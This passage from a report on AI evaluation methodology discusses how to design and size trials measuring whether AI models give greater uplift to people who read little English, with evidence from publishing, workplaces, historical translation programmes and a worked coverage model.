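The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend measuring participants' AI literacy and subject expertise first, then randomising separately within each level. This makes the groups with and without AI comparable within a language. To compare languages, researchers also have to compare experienced L speakers with experienced English readers, and beginners with beginners, which removes the false interaction in the example. Training participants beforehand can also reduce differences in AI literacy. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the Active Site trial, everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in.

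Matching people on schooling and income works the same way, but it can produce unrepresentative samples. A Cambodian student whose schooling and family income match those of a Boston undergraduate probably reads English well, so a closely matched Khmer group might contain nobody like Sophea. Matching also cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as whether a school had a working laboratory.

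A reading test in English allows another check. If L speakers gain more because they cannot use English sources, uplift should be smaller among those who read English better. But people with better English have often had better schooling, so this pattern would be suggestive at best.

Testing bilinguals comes closest to assigning people a language at random. Researchers can randomly assign each person to work in English or Khmer, and restrict the web pages, manuals and model to that language. Schooling and income then balance out between the two groups. However, the result applies only to bilinguals. Someone who studied biology in English brings that knowledge to the Khmer version of the task, so their Khmer baseline will be higher than that of someone who knows only Khmer.

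A trial needs fewer participants if each bilingual works in both languages, but the language they use first can affect their behaviour in the second. In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked people to write two charity advertisements with an AI assistant, one in English and one in Spanish. Those who used the Spanish assistant first used the English one less. The order did not change how persuasive the advertisements were, but it might matter more on a task where people need the model. Researchers should randomise the order and check whether the results from each participant's first task alone match those from all the tasks together.

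### How many people the trial needs

An interaction is much harder to detect than uplift in one language. In the earlier example, AI raised the success rate by 10 points among English readers (from 10% to 20%) and by 6 points among L speakers (from 2% to 8%), so the interaction was −4 points. The required sample size can be calculated in three steps.

1. **Add up the random variation.** If a share *p* of a group succeeds, the variance of one person's result is *p*(1 − *p*). For the four groups this is 0.09, 0.16, 0.0196 and 0.0736, which add up to 0.3432. With *n* people in each group, the variance of the estimated interaction is 0.3432 ÷ *n*. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.
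2. **Decide how clear the result must be.** Under the usual 5% rule, an estimate counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that test, known as 80% power, the true interaction must be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in all.
3. **Solve for *n*.** The interaction is 0.04, so

n = 2.80² × 0.3432 ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,680

The trial needs about 1,680 people in each group, or about 6,700 in total. Detecting uplift within one language would take only about 200 people per group, so a trial with 800 people could probably show that AI helps both English readers and L speakers, but not which of them gains more. The *Principles and Guidelines* advise planning for about four times as many people to test an interaction as to test a main effect. That rule applies when the interaction is as large as the average uplift. Here the interaction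 is 4 points, half the average uplift of 8, so the trial needs four times as many people again. The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would raise the total to about 11,400.

Measuring uplift as a risk ratio helps only a little. The ratio is 2 in English and 4 in L, but detecting that difference would take about 1,200 people per group, because the ratio in L depends on the few people who succeed without AI.

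The largest of the uplift trials described earlier, by Gupta and colleagues, had 527 participants, less than a twelfth of 6,700. They were split across four subjects, with three groups per subject and 35 to 49 people in each group. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people to recruit them. At the same recruitment rate, a trial of 6,700 would need about 90,000 invitations, half of them to speakers of L.

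Far fewer people are needed if the interaction is large. With the success rates invented for Hannah and Sophea, the interaction is 25 points, and the same formula gives about 85 people per group, or 340 in all. A trial of realistic size could therefore detect a large difference between languages, but finding no difference would not rule out a modest one.

All these figures depend on guessing the success rates beforehand, and such guesses have been inaccurate even for trials in English. Active Site planned for 90% power, but success rates on its main outcome were so low that the researchers later calculated only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had also predicted far more successes than occurred. A pilot in each language would be a better guide than an expert's estimate.

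### Getting more from fewer people

The choice of task matters most. For comparing languages, a task that about half of English readers can finish without AI would work better than one that almost nobody can. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends the harder kind because it leaves the most room for uplift. But if nobody in either language succeeds without AI, the baselines look equal however much the reading material in the two languages differs. A task can also be too hard for everyone. In Reflection's trial of its Beam model, which had ten people in each group, 17 of the 20 scored zero. The group averages were 0.4 and 6.6, but the difference came from only three people.

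#### Graded outcomes

Scoring partial progress captures information that a pass-or-fail score misses. Active Site divided its four main tasks into steps, and for 21 of the 22 steps it tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it, although the final success rates did not clearly differ. The Los Alamos pilot suggests splitting a procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second.

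Suppose researchers score each person out of 100, scores within a group have a standard deviation of 20, and the interaction is 8 points. The formula becomes

n = 2.80² × (4 × 20²) ÷ 8² = 196

or about 780 people in all. The saving depends on the interaction being large compared with the spread of scores, which researchers would have to check in a pilot. A partial score can also mislead if the early steps are easy and the last one is what counts.

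#### Several short tasks per person

People differ greatly in ability, and a trial can remove much of this variation by comparing each person with themselves. Each participant might do eight short tasks, four with the model and four without. The tasks could be harmless exercises such as planning a cell-culture schedule, working out a dilution or diagnosing a contaminated flask from a photograph.

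Keep the standard deviation of 20 for a single task, and suppose half of that variance of 400 comes from lasting differences between people. These cancel out within each person. If true uplift also varies between people, with a standard deviation of 10, the variance of one person's measured uplift is

200 ÷ 4 + 200 ÷ 4 + 10² = 200

and the number of people needed in each language is

2.80² × (200 + 200) ÷ 8² = 49

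About 100 people could then do the work of 780. But people may learn from the model and use that knowledge in later tasks without it, which would make uplift look too small. Researchers can vary the order and have equal numbers attempt each task with and without AI. Eight short tasks are also a poor substitute for weeks in a laboratory, where AI has helped less than it has on computer-based tasks.

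#### Borrowing strength across languages

With small trials in many languages, a hierarchical model can combine them. It treats the uplift in each language as one of a family of related values and pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose uplift averages 14 points across languages and typically varies by 5 points between them. A small Khmer trial finds 30 points with a standard error of 10. The weight on the Khmer result is 5² ÷ (5² + 10²) = 0.2, so the combined estimate is

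0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 14 ≈ 17 points

Pooling results across languages in one statistical model usually reduces error, because an extreme result from a small trial is often partly luck. But if uplift in Khmer really is exceptional, pooling will obscure that. Including information such as each language's coverage would help, since the Khmer estimate would then draw mostly on results from languages with similarly little material. The method needs more than two or three languages to estimate how much uplift typically varies between them. A multilingual team should specify the model before the trial, whereas Active Site pooled its tasks this way only afterward.

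The Los Alamos researchers doubt that uplift trials should aim for statistical power. They argue that people vary too much, and they prefer detailed records of where and why participants get stuck. This makes sense for a laboratory trial with ten people, and such records could show, for instance, that Khmer speakers fail because they don't know the name of an enzyme. But the records can't show which group gains more, and for short tasks it seems feasible to recruit enough participants to find out.

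### Keeping the task the same

If the Khmer version of a task is harder than the English one, the trial's results will mix the difficulty of the task with the effect of language. A literal translation does not prevent this. When AI safety institutes tested models in ten languages in 2025, one copyright prompt was about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese reviewers were working in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested what it was supposed to.

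Two biologists who speak both languages should therefore translate each task independently and agree on a final version, and a few native speakers should try it before the trial. The scoring rubric needs the same treatment, because a rubric that awards a point for naming a particular brand of growth medium, for example, would penalise people who buy another.

As with tests of models, translating only from English leaves out questions that native speakers would ask, while separate tasks in each language are hard to compare. A compromise is to write half the tasks in English and half in Khmer, then translate each set into the other language. If Khmer speakers gain more only on the tasks first written in Khmer, the tasks' original language probably explains part of the interaction.

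Physical results avoid much of the problem. Active Site used a machine to count participants' cells and measure how many were alive, and a cell count means the same in any language. Laboratories still need equivalent equipment, materials and power supplies, because a Khmer group working through power cuts would do worse for reasons unrelated to what its members can read.

### Keeping the grading the same

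Written answers need graders who can read them, and expert graders are already expensive in one language. Gupta and colleagues used 46 technical experts and 32 operations experts. Two of each kind rated every plan, and another joined them when scores differed widely. A second language would require a similar panel with native fluency.

Graders in one language may be stricter than those in another. If Khmer graders take an extra 5 points off every answer, scores with and without AI fall equally, so the difference between them is unaffected, but uplift measured as a ratio or a change in pass rate can still shift. To measure strictness, researchers can have about 50 answers translated in each direction and ask both panels to grade the same set. Translating every answer into English for a single panel would be simpler but could distort the scores, because a translator may clarify a confused answer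 or muddle a clear one.

Errors that depend on whether the participant used AI are more serious. Suppose AI raises the true pass rate from 10% to 20% in both languages, and grading in English is perfect. In L, the grader wrongly passes 5% of the failed answers written without AI, but 15% of the failed answers written with AI, because those read fluently. The measured pass rates in L are then 14.5% and 32%, so uplift appears to be 17.5 points instead of 10. This false 7.5-point interaction is nearly twice as large as the real one in the sample-size calculation.

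#### The joint tests of 2025

The best evidence on grading across languages comes from the joint tests of 2025, although they tested whether models' safeguards held rather than measuring uplift. Singapore led the multilingual exercise with government institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated over 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers then judged the answers too.

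*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the automated judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Share of answers on which the automated judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
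| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. An automated grader in an uplift trial could similarly reward an answer that sounds careful but gives the wrong incubation time.

An early summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), highlighted disagreements in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. But scarce training data explains the full results poorly, since Japanese had the most disagreement and Kiswahili had some of the least. The ranking is also uncertain. Some languages had only part of the test, and the Cantonese set left out the prompts designed to trick models, which caused the most disagreement in other languages. Most languages had few reviewers, who sometimes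 changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and each language was run only once. The results show that automated grading can be much less reliable in one language than in another, but they don't show which languages will be less reliable with a different grader and task.

A later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two automated judges as well as human reviewers, and tried giving the judges their instructions in the language of the task. For an uplift trial, researchers should have people grade a random sample from all four groups and compare their marks with the automated ones group by group, because the overall agreement rate could be high even if most of the errors were in the L group with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, though written for tests of models, recommends reporting a statistic for agreement between graders and saying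 whether anyone checked the automated grader against human experts.

Graders should also not know who used AI. Removing names and shuffling the answers helps, but graders may still recognize AI-written text by its style. Asking graders to guess each participant's group would show how well the blinding worked.

### Safety, secrecy and the control group

A harmless proxy task protects participants and the public and makes a multilingual trial much easier to run. The Los Alamos researchers put safety first among their criteria and apply it to failures as well as successes, so that no likely mistake should produce anything dangerous. A Khmer trial would need safety training, consent forms and supervisors in Khmer, as well as ethical review in Cambodia. Payment needs thought too, because a sum that is modest in Boston could pressure a student in Phnom Penh to take part.

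Each language added to a trial that uses hazardous material brings in more people and services that could leak it. The Frontier Model Forum warns about translators, translation websites and annotation platforms that have not been vetted for such content. Export controls may also forbid sharing test items with experts in another country, including the native speakers most needed for the trial. Most questions about language could be studied just as well with a harmless task such as cell culture. If a government laboratory must use sensitive tasks, it should employ vetted translators and run any translation software on its own computers.

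Any uplift trial is at risk if its control group uses AI. Active Site supplied the computers and phones, blocked AI services on the devices and the network, and barred participants from studying the tasks outside the laboratory. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI for help. Excluding these four did not change the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

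Secret chatbot use by control participants can create a false difference between languages. Suppose true uplift is 20 points in both languages, and control participants who secretly use a chatbot get all of that benefit. If 5% of English controls and 25% of L controls do so, measured uplift is 19 points in English and 15 in L. L speakers may have more reason to cheat because their permitted sources are worse. A list of blocked sites compiled by an American team could also miss a chatbot popular in Cambodia or one inside a messaging app, so local staff should help write the list.

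The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend logging what participants do and keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, whatever tools they used. A second analysis can estimate the effect on those who followed the rules. Dropping participants who broke the rules would be riskier, because those who turn to a chatbot may be the ones who were struggling.

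## Evidence on who gains most when language barriers fall

No published uplift trial compares people who read English with people who don't. The next best evidence comes from ordinary work, scientific publishing and history, where researchers have measured what happened when people gained or lost access to AI, translation or foreign research. Much of this evidence concerns a different benefit from the one Sophea needs. A Chinese biologist who uses a chatbot to polish a paper's English already knows the biology. Sophea doesn't know how to culture cells, so a model gives her uplift only if it helps her learn or do something technical.

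### Scientists who write in English

Scientists who start using language models publish more papers, and the increase is larger among those who probably learned English as a second language. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints from three repositories. They looked for abstracts that a model had probably helped to write, then compared authors' output before and after their first such abstract with the output of similar authors who had none. Depending on the repository, output rose by 43.0% to 89.3% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 23.7% to 46.2% among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

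Peer-reviewed articles show a similar difference. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, followed 107,418 social scientists from 2019 to 2025. They identified researchers whose titles and abstracts began using more of the words that chatbots favour, and matched them with researchers who had similar publication records. By 2025, the AI-assisted writers' output had risen relative to their matches by 57% in native English-speaking countries and by 97% in countries whose languages are distant from English, such as China, Japan and Cambodia.

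A larger percentage rise does not necessarily mean more extra papers. Similarly, the L speakers in the earlier example had the higher risk ratio but gained fewer percentage points. Researchers in distant-language countries gained more papers only if their output without AI was more than about 59% of that in English-speaking countries (57 ÷ 97).

Neither study shows that AI caused the increase, since researchers with several papers nearly finished may have had more reason to try a chatbot. Names and countries also indicate a researcher's language only roughly. The distant-language group includes Finland, where most researchers read English well, and *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) points out that a scholar working in the United States may have learned English late in life. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Kwon and Yang, who found that growth in computer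 science publications after ChatGPT did not close the gap in output between native and non-native English speakers.

Most of the gain is probably in writing. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in more than 2 million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, that share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The rise tended to be larger where adults' English was weaker. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) finds that the style of AI-assisted papers has moved towards American English. People evidently use AI more where writing English takes more effort, but Sophea does not have to write English to passage her cells.

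Two results suggest that AI may give scientists more than better English. Filimonovic and colleagues found larger increases in fields that rely on programming (97%) than in those that rely on writing (62%), although the programming group contained only 2,122 researchers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached one preprint repository through Bing opened books 26.3% more often than before, relative to visitors from Google. They also read newer and less-cited work. Finding unfamiliar sources is much closer to what Sophea needs than better English is. However, the study doesn't break down its reading results by language, so it can't show whether people with weak English benefited more.

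### Workplaces and classrooms

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents who received an AI assistant at different times. On average, the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with it. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster and slightly worse. The assistant also improved agents' English, particularly for those outside the United States.

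Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that agents also learned from the assistant, so part of the gain probably came from better knowledge of the job. This supports the view that people who start with less knowledge gain more. But the inexperienced agents did not necessarily have weak English, and everyone in the study had enough training to do the work.

Classroom research separates the effect of language from that of knowledge more cleanly, though without AI. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes an experiment by Roussel and colleagues in which 294 students learned less from material in a foreign language than from the same material in their own. It also describes a study by Soosai Raj and colleagues in which programming students whose main language was not English learned about linked lists, a way of storing data, better when taught in English and Tamil than in English alone. A clear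 explanation in Khmer should therefore teach a Khmer speaker with weak English more than an equally good one in English.

*Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) tested a bilingual AI tutor for Mandarin-speaking computing students on 91 posts from a course forum. The tutor answered 84% correctly and helpfully, and translated 77% of them well. The study did not measure what students learned from the answers, or what they would have learned from the course's human staff.

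### Japan's translated manuals

The best historical evidence on acquiring technical knowledge comes from nineteenth-century Japan. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 major languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, while 71 books were in Arabic.

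Japanese readers were in much the same position until their government paid for a large translation programme. Japanese had no words for many of the new machines and processes, so the government first produced technical dictionaries. Translations followed, most of them by government employees. By 1890, Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French. Between 1883 and 1896, the share of manufactured goods in Japan's exports tripled.

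The timing could have other causes, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries. They measured how closely the wording of each industry's English manuals resembled that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals resembled the patents much more than charcoal manuals did, so textile makers had more to learn from the new books. In industries one standard deviation higher on this measure, exports grew 12 percentage points faster per year and productivity grew 1.2 points faster.

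Two comparisons strengthen the case that the books mattered. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations, although the country had opened to free trade in 1858 and begun major reforms in 1868. Regions that used English, French, German or Italian showed a similar but weaker pattern, while other regions on average did not. But the same industries may have benefited from imported machines or foreign engineers at about the same time. Juhász and colleagues call access to technical knowledge necessary for industrialisation, "although not sufficient".

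We can't infer the size of Sophea's gain from the effect in Japan. Japanese manufacturers went from almost no technical books to thousands, and they had money, workers and decades to use them. Sophea has a week and already has a translation program. The vocabulary problem may still apply, because a model explaining an uncommon technique in Khmer might have to use terms few Khmer readers know.

*Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) used data on 800,000 translations to study the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. After the collapse, translations from Western languages into the languages of Communist countries rose fourfold. The change was most complete in the countries outside the Soviet Union and in the Baltic states. The increase shows that politics had kept many books out, but not how much people learned from them once they arrived.

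### Patents in Japanese and Chinese

Patents offer a more recent test, in which Americans faced the language barrier. Until November 2000, an application filed only in Japan and the United States appeared in Japanese after 18 months but in English only when the US patent was granted. US law then changed so that the English version also appeared after 18 months.

Higham and Nagaoka, in *Language Barriers and the Speed of Knowledge Diffusion*, measured how long inventors took to first cite these applications. Before the change, US inventors took about 31% longer than Japanese inventors. Afterwards, about half of that extra delay disappeared. Only inventors in small firms benefited, probably because large firms had already been paying for translations. The benefit was almost entirely confined to high-quality applications.

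Machine translation had a similar effect on Chinese patents. In September 2013, Google added English translations of many of them to its patent search. *Patents and knowledge diffusion* (2022) compares these with Chinese patents that Google did not translate until 2016, and finds that translation led US inventors to cite the first group more.

Both results support the Frontier Model Forum's point that English readers also miss knowledge in other languages. They also show that how much people benefit depends on what else they can afford. A company with a translation budget is like the well-funded team described earlier, whose baseline is already close to that of English readers.

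*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019) reports that a new translation system raised exports on an online marketplace by 10.9%. This is good evidence that language barriers cost money, but understanding what a seller is offering is much easier than learning a laboratory technique.

These studies all measure the value of translation, but Sophea's baseline already includes a free translation program, so most of a new model's uplift would have to come from things that program cannot do, such as finding the right page or working out from her description why the cells died.

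### Cheaper books and lost journals

Two wartime episodes changed access to foreign research without changing its language. They help show who benefits from access and what else a person needs to use the research.

In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books. Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, studied the reprints in chemistry and mathematics. Prices fell by 25% on average, and citations by English-language authors rose by 67% relative to citations by authors writing in other languages and citations of similar Swiss books that kept their copyrights. Much of the benefit went to scientists at less wealthy institutions, whose libraries could now buy the books. The reprints were still in German, which most American scientists could read at the time, according to NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights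 Boosted US Math and Science* (2018).

The same price cut raised citations much more in mathematics than in chemistry. Biasi and Moser had expected this, because mathematicians need little more than pen and paper while chemists need a laboratory. This is consistent with the uplift trials, in which AI helped more on computer-based tasks than on laboratory work. A new source of information may help Sophea less if she also lacks equipment such as an incubator.

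The First World War made it harder for scientists to follow research from the opposing side. It delayed foreign journals and stopped scientists on opposing sides from meeting, and the Allies kept up a boycott of German and Austrian scientists afterwards. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that the share of citations going to recent research from the other side fell by about 85%. Citations to the other side's prewar research did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably left out the newer work because they had not seen it, not because they refused to cite it.

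Scientists who had depended on the best foreign research then produced less. The number of papers published by American biochemists, who had relied on research from the other side, fell by about 30% relative to American biologists, who had relied on domestic research. In absolute terms, scientists with above-average productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest.

Iaria and colleagues conclude that access to the newest research benefits better scientists more. Part of the difference arises because someone who publishes ten papers a year can lose more of them than someone who publishes one. The study also concerns frontier discoveries, which a beginner in cell culture does not need. Still, the finding is a serious objection to the idea that those who know least always gain most from new information, since using it takes some training.

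### Who uses chatbots, and in which language

Developers can see who uses their models, which could in principle show where people find them most useful. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sampled 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They included up to 250 regular users from each of 227 countries and territories and used a language model to sort the conversations by purpose.

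In two thirds of the countries, most people used the chatbot mainly for schooling. Use for schooling was more common in poorer countries, and leisure use was more common in richer ones. This pattern fits the idea that people with fewer books and teachers turn to AI to learn, but Daepp and Slaughter offer two other explanations. Students may be the first to adopt AI anywhere, and poorer countries are at an earlier stage of adoption. People in richer countries may also have used other chatbots for their paid work.

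In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of the population who knew English. African languages were almost absent from the conversations. People rarely used a language other than English unless models scored at least about 65% in it on a standard test, and models averaged 41% in the African languages.

Most early users in these regions were therefore probably people who could write to a chatbot in English. Sophea can't, so we can learn little about her from a record of what they did. Models have also become much better in small languages since 2024, which may have led people like her to start using them.

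#### Why use does not measure uplift

A conversation log records what a person did with a model, but not what they would have done without it. Suppose Hannah and Sophea both ask why their cells are floating and get the same good answer. Their logs would look alike, even though Hannah could have found the answer in a forum within minutes and Sophea might never have found it. Heavy use is not a reliable sign of uplift either, since people may ask a chatbot hundreds of questions only because it is quicker than looking things up.

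The same problem applies to developers' reports on accounts they banned for misuse. A report that someone used a model for translation or background research shows that the model was useful enough to try, but not that it provided uplift, since free translation programs and search engines might have done the job nearly as well. These reports also cover only the people developers caught, and a developer may be better at spotting misuse in English than in Khmer.

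### Cost, connections and practice

A model gives no uplift to people who can't use it. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack basics such as electricity, an internet connection or a computer. More than half of working-age people use AI in some rich countries, compared with under 10% in some of the poorest. AI use is lower in countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Laos and Malawi, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that adoption in such countries is 20% lower than other factors would predict.

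Low adoption lowers a population's average gain but not the gain of the people who use AI. Suppose 10% of students like Sophea and 50% of students like Hannah have a model, and those who have one gain 35 and 10 points respectively, as in the first example. Averaged over all students, with or without a model, the gain is 3.5 points for Sophea's group and 5 for Hannah's. An education ministry would care about these averages. An assessor worried about a determined person should assume that the person will find a connection, and should therefore use the 35-point figure.

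Poor internet connections can also make AI more valuable, because a chatbot's answer uses far less data than a web page. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who had a chatbot on WhatsApp. Loading one web search result took about 3,100 times as much data as an AI answer. By 2024, a thousand AI answers cost $0.30 in total, while the data alone for a thousand search results cost $2.41. Independent teachers who did not know which source each result came from rated the AI answers as more helpful. They found inaccurate information in 10% of the AI answers and 31% of the search results.

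For 74% of the teachers' questions, at least one of the top five search results contained most of the main ideas in the AI answer. The information was therefore usually available without AI, but only a quarter of surveyed teachers used web search for teaching at least once a month. An assessor who assumed that teachers would search would set the baseline too high and underestimate what the chatbot added. Language does not explain the low use of search, since the chatbot worked in English, Sierra Leone's official language, and 95% of surveyed teachers spoke English at home. In a comparison between countries, an assessor could easily mistake the effect of expensive internet data for an effect of language.

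Practice with AI matters too. Liu and colleagues found that scientists who had already published AI research increased their use of AI writing more than others did, and that this difference was larger in non-English-speaking countries. In Sierra Leone, the few teachers with a bachelor's degree used the chatbot more than twice as much as the rest, although the difference was not statistically significant. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped the stronger businesses more. People with fewer alternatives may not gain more if they have never learned how to question a chatbot or judge its answers. Sophea would face both problems if the model were also weaker in Khmer.

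### The user with the most to gain

The evidence suggests that the people who gain most have enough training to act on technical advice but few ways to get it. They read little English, can't afford a translator, have no bilingual colleague, and have access to a model that works well in their language. Sophea fits this description if the model's Khmer is good. Someone who left school at twelve fits it less well, because they may not be able to use the answers, and a large company hardly fits it.

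This also explains why the findings on skill appear to conflict. The support agents and early-career researchers who gained most were less experienced than their colleagues, but they already knew the basics of their work. None of these studies included people with no relevant training.

There is fairly strong evidence that readable, affordable technical text helps people who previously lacked it. The evidence spans several countries and periods and includes comparisons that rule out many other explanations, although the outcomes measured were exports, citations and papers. There is much weaker evidence that a current AI model gives such people more uplift than it gives English readers. The studies of AI mostly measure writing or use, and none compares people's success at a technical task with and without a model in two languages.

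## Combining the estimates and using them in risk decisions

Since no trial has compared uplift in two languages, an assessor who needs a figure has to build one from three estimates. These are how much of the relevant information a person can find without the model, how much of the rest the model supplies, and how much of the information the task requires. The numbers in the example below are invented, but the method would be the same with real ones.

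### From coverage to success

Let *A* be a person's coverage of the checklist without the model, and let *q* be the share of the missing items that they get from the model. Their coverage with the model is then

A + (1 − A)q

The first user speaks L, reads a little English and has a translation program. The coverage formula gave this user a coverage of 0.66. If the model supplies half of the missing 0.34, coverage rises to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83.

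The second user reads English and finds 85% of the items in the time available. The model works better in English and supplies 70% of the rest, which brings coverage to 95.5%.

The third speaks L and is fluent in English. This person finds 15% of the items in L and 85% of the rest in English, or about 87% in total. With the model, which they question in English, they find about 96%.

Testers can easily set *q* too high. It describes what people get from the model, and in the Scale AI trial, novices using models scored far lower than the models did alone. It also applies only to the items a person could not find, which are likely to be the obscure ones that models know less well.

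Suppose a person needs ten items of information to complete a task, and finding one does not affect the chance of finding another. The chance of success is then coverage raised to the tenth power. For the first user without the model, this is 0.66¹⁰, or about 1.6%.

| User | Coverage without and with the model | Gain in coverage | Success without and with the model | Gain in success | Risk ratio |
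|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L speaker with translation | 66%, 83% | 17 points | 1.6%, 15.5% | 14 points | 9.9 |
| English reader | 85%, 95.5% | 10.5 points | 19.7%, 63.1% | 43 points | 3.2 |
| L speaker fluent in English | 87%, 96% | 9 points | 24.8%, 67.2% | 42 points | 2.7 |

The L speaker with translation gains the most coverage and has the highest risk ratio, but the English reader's success rate rises by three times as many percentage points, because acquiring the last few items raises the chance of success the most. Of the ten items, the L speaker lacks an average of 3.4 without the model and 1.7 with it, so usually at least one is missing and the attempt fails. The English reader's average falls from 1.5 missing items to about 0.45, so the English reader often has all ten. In terms of the earlier identity, the model widens the gap between their success rates from 18 percentage points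 to 48.

Unlike the gain in points, the ratio depends only on the proportional rise in coverage. The L speaker's coverage grows by a factor of 1.258 and the English reader's by 1.124, so with ten items the ratios are about 9.9 (1.258¹⁰) and 3.2 (1.124¹⁰). The L speaker would have the higher ratio however many items the task needed. Who gains more points, however, depends on the number of items. With three items the L speaker gains slightly more (28 points against 26), and with four the English reader does (31 against 28).

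#### Tasks that forgive a gap

Most real tasks can still succeed when one piece of information is missing. A person may guess a setting correctly or find it on a second try. The next table shows results for the same coverage figures if people can succeed with fewer than ten items.

| Items needed | L speaker with translation | Gain | English reader | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.6% to 15.5% | 14 points | 19.7% to 63.1% | 43 points |
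| At least nine | 9.6% to 47.3% | 38 points | 54.4% to 92.8% | 38 points |
| At least eight | 28.4% to 76.6% | 48 points | 82.0% to 99.1% | 17 points |

When eight items are enough, the comparison of who gains more reverses, even though the people and the model are the same, because the English reader usually succeeds without help and has little left to gain. An assessor who knows every coverage figure exactly could therefore still get the comparison wrong by misjudging how many items a person can miss and still succeed. Specialists can estimate this number by going through the checklist and marking which items a beginner could do without.

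The result also depends on the assumption that people find each item independently. One good manual may contain eight of the answers, so that a person gets all eight or none. If items are bundled this way, more people have all ten, and more have very few, than the calculation predicts. In the extreme case, where a person finds everything or nothing, success equals coverage and the L speaker gains more.

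#### Hands-on skill

All these figures assume that anyone with the right information succeeds. In the Active Site trial, only 41% of people in the AI group who used the right DNA and method got a result. If 40% of well-informed people can carry out the ten-item task, every success rate falls to 40% of its former value, and the ratios between them stay the same. AI then raises the L speaker's rate from 0.6% to 6.2% (about 6 points) and the English reader's from 7.9% to 25.2% (about 17 points).

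The skill figures would not stay the same if the model also taught people to work better with their hands, or if one group had less chance to practise. An L speaker who cannot follow the narration of a video may have a lower skill figure as well as lower coverage. Skill therefore needs its own estimate for each group, but for most tasks there is hardly any evidence to base one on.

### Putting ranges on the inputs

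A single figure such as 14 points doesn't show how little an assessor may know about *m*, the share of missing items that translation and search recover, or about *q*. To show this uncertainty, the assessor can give each input a low and a high value consistent with the evidence, then change one input at a time to see how much the result changes.

The arithmetic is easier with the share of items a person lacks. For the L speaker without the model, this is

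(1 − o)(1 − e)(1 − m) = 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.34

where *o* and *e* are the shares from local sources and from English. With the model, the person lacks 0.34 × (1 − q) = 0.17. For the task that needs all ten items, before any allowance for skill, plausible ranges give these results:

| Input | Central value | Range | L speaker's gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *o*, found in L | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 13 to 15 points |
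| *e*, found in English | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 11 to 17 points |
| *m*, recovered by translation and search | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 6 to 24 points |
| *q*, supplied by the model | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 5 to 33 points |

The count of material in L may have taken months, but it hardly affects the answer. *q* matters most. *m* comes second because better translation also raises the baseline, which cancels part of the gain. An assessor with money for one more study should use it to improve the estimate of *q*.

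The ranking partly reflects how wide the ranges are. If a good study narrowed *q* to between 0.45 and 0.55, *m* would become the main source of uncertainty. The purpose of the exercise is to identify the measurement that would reduce the uncertainty most.

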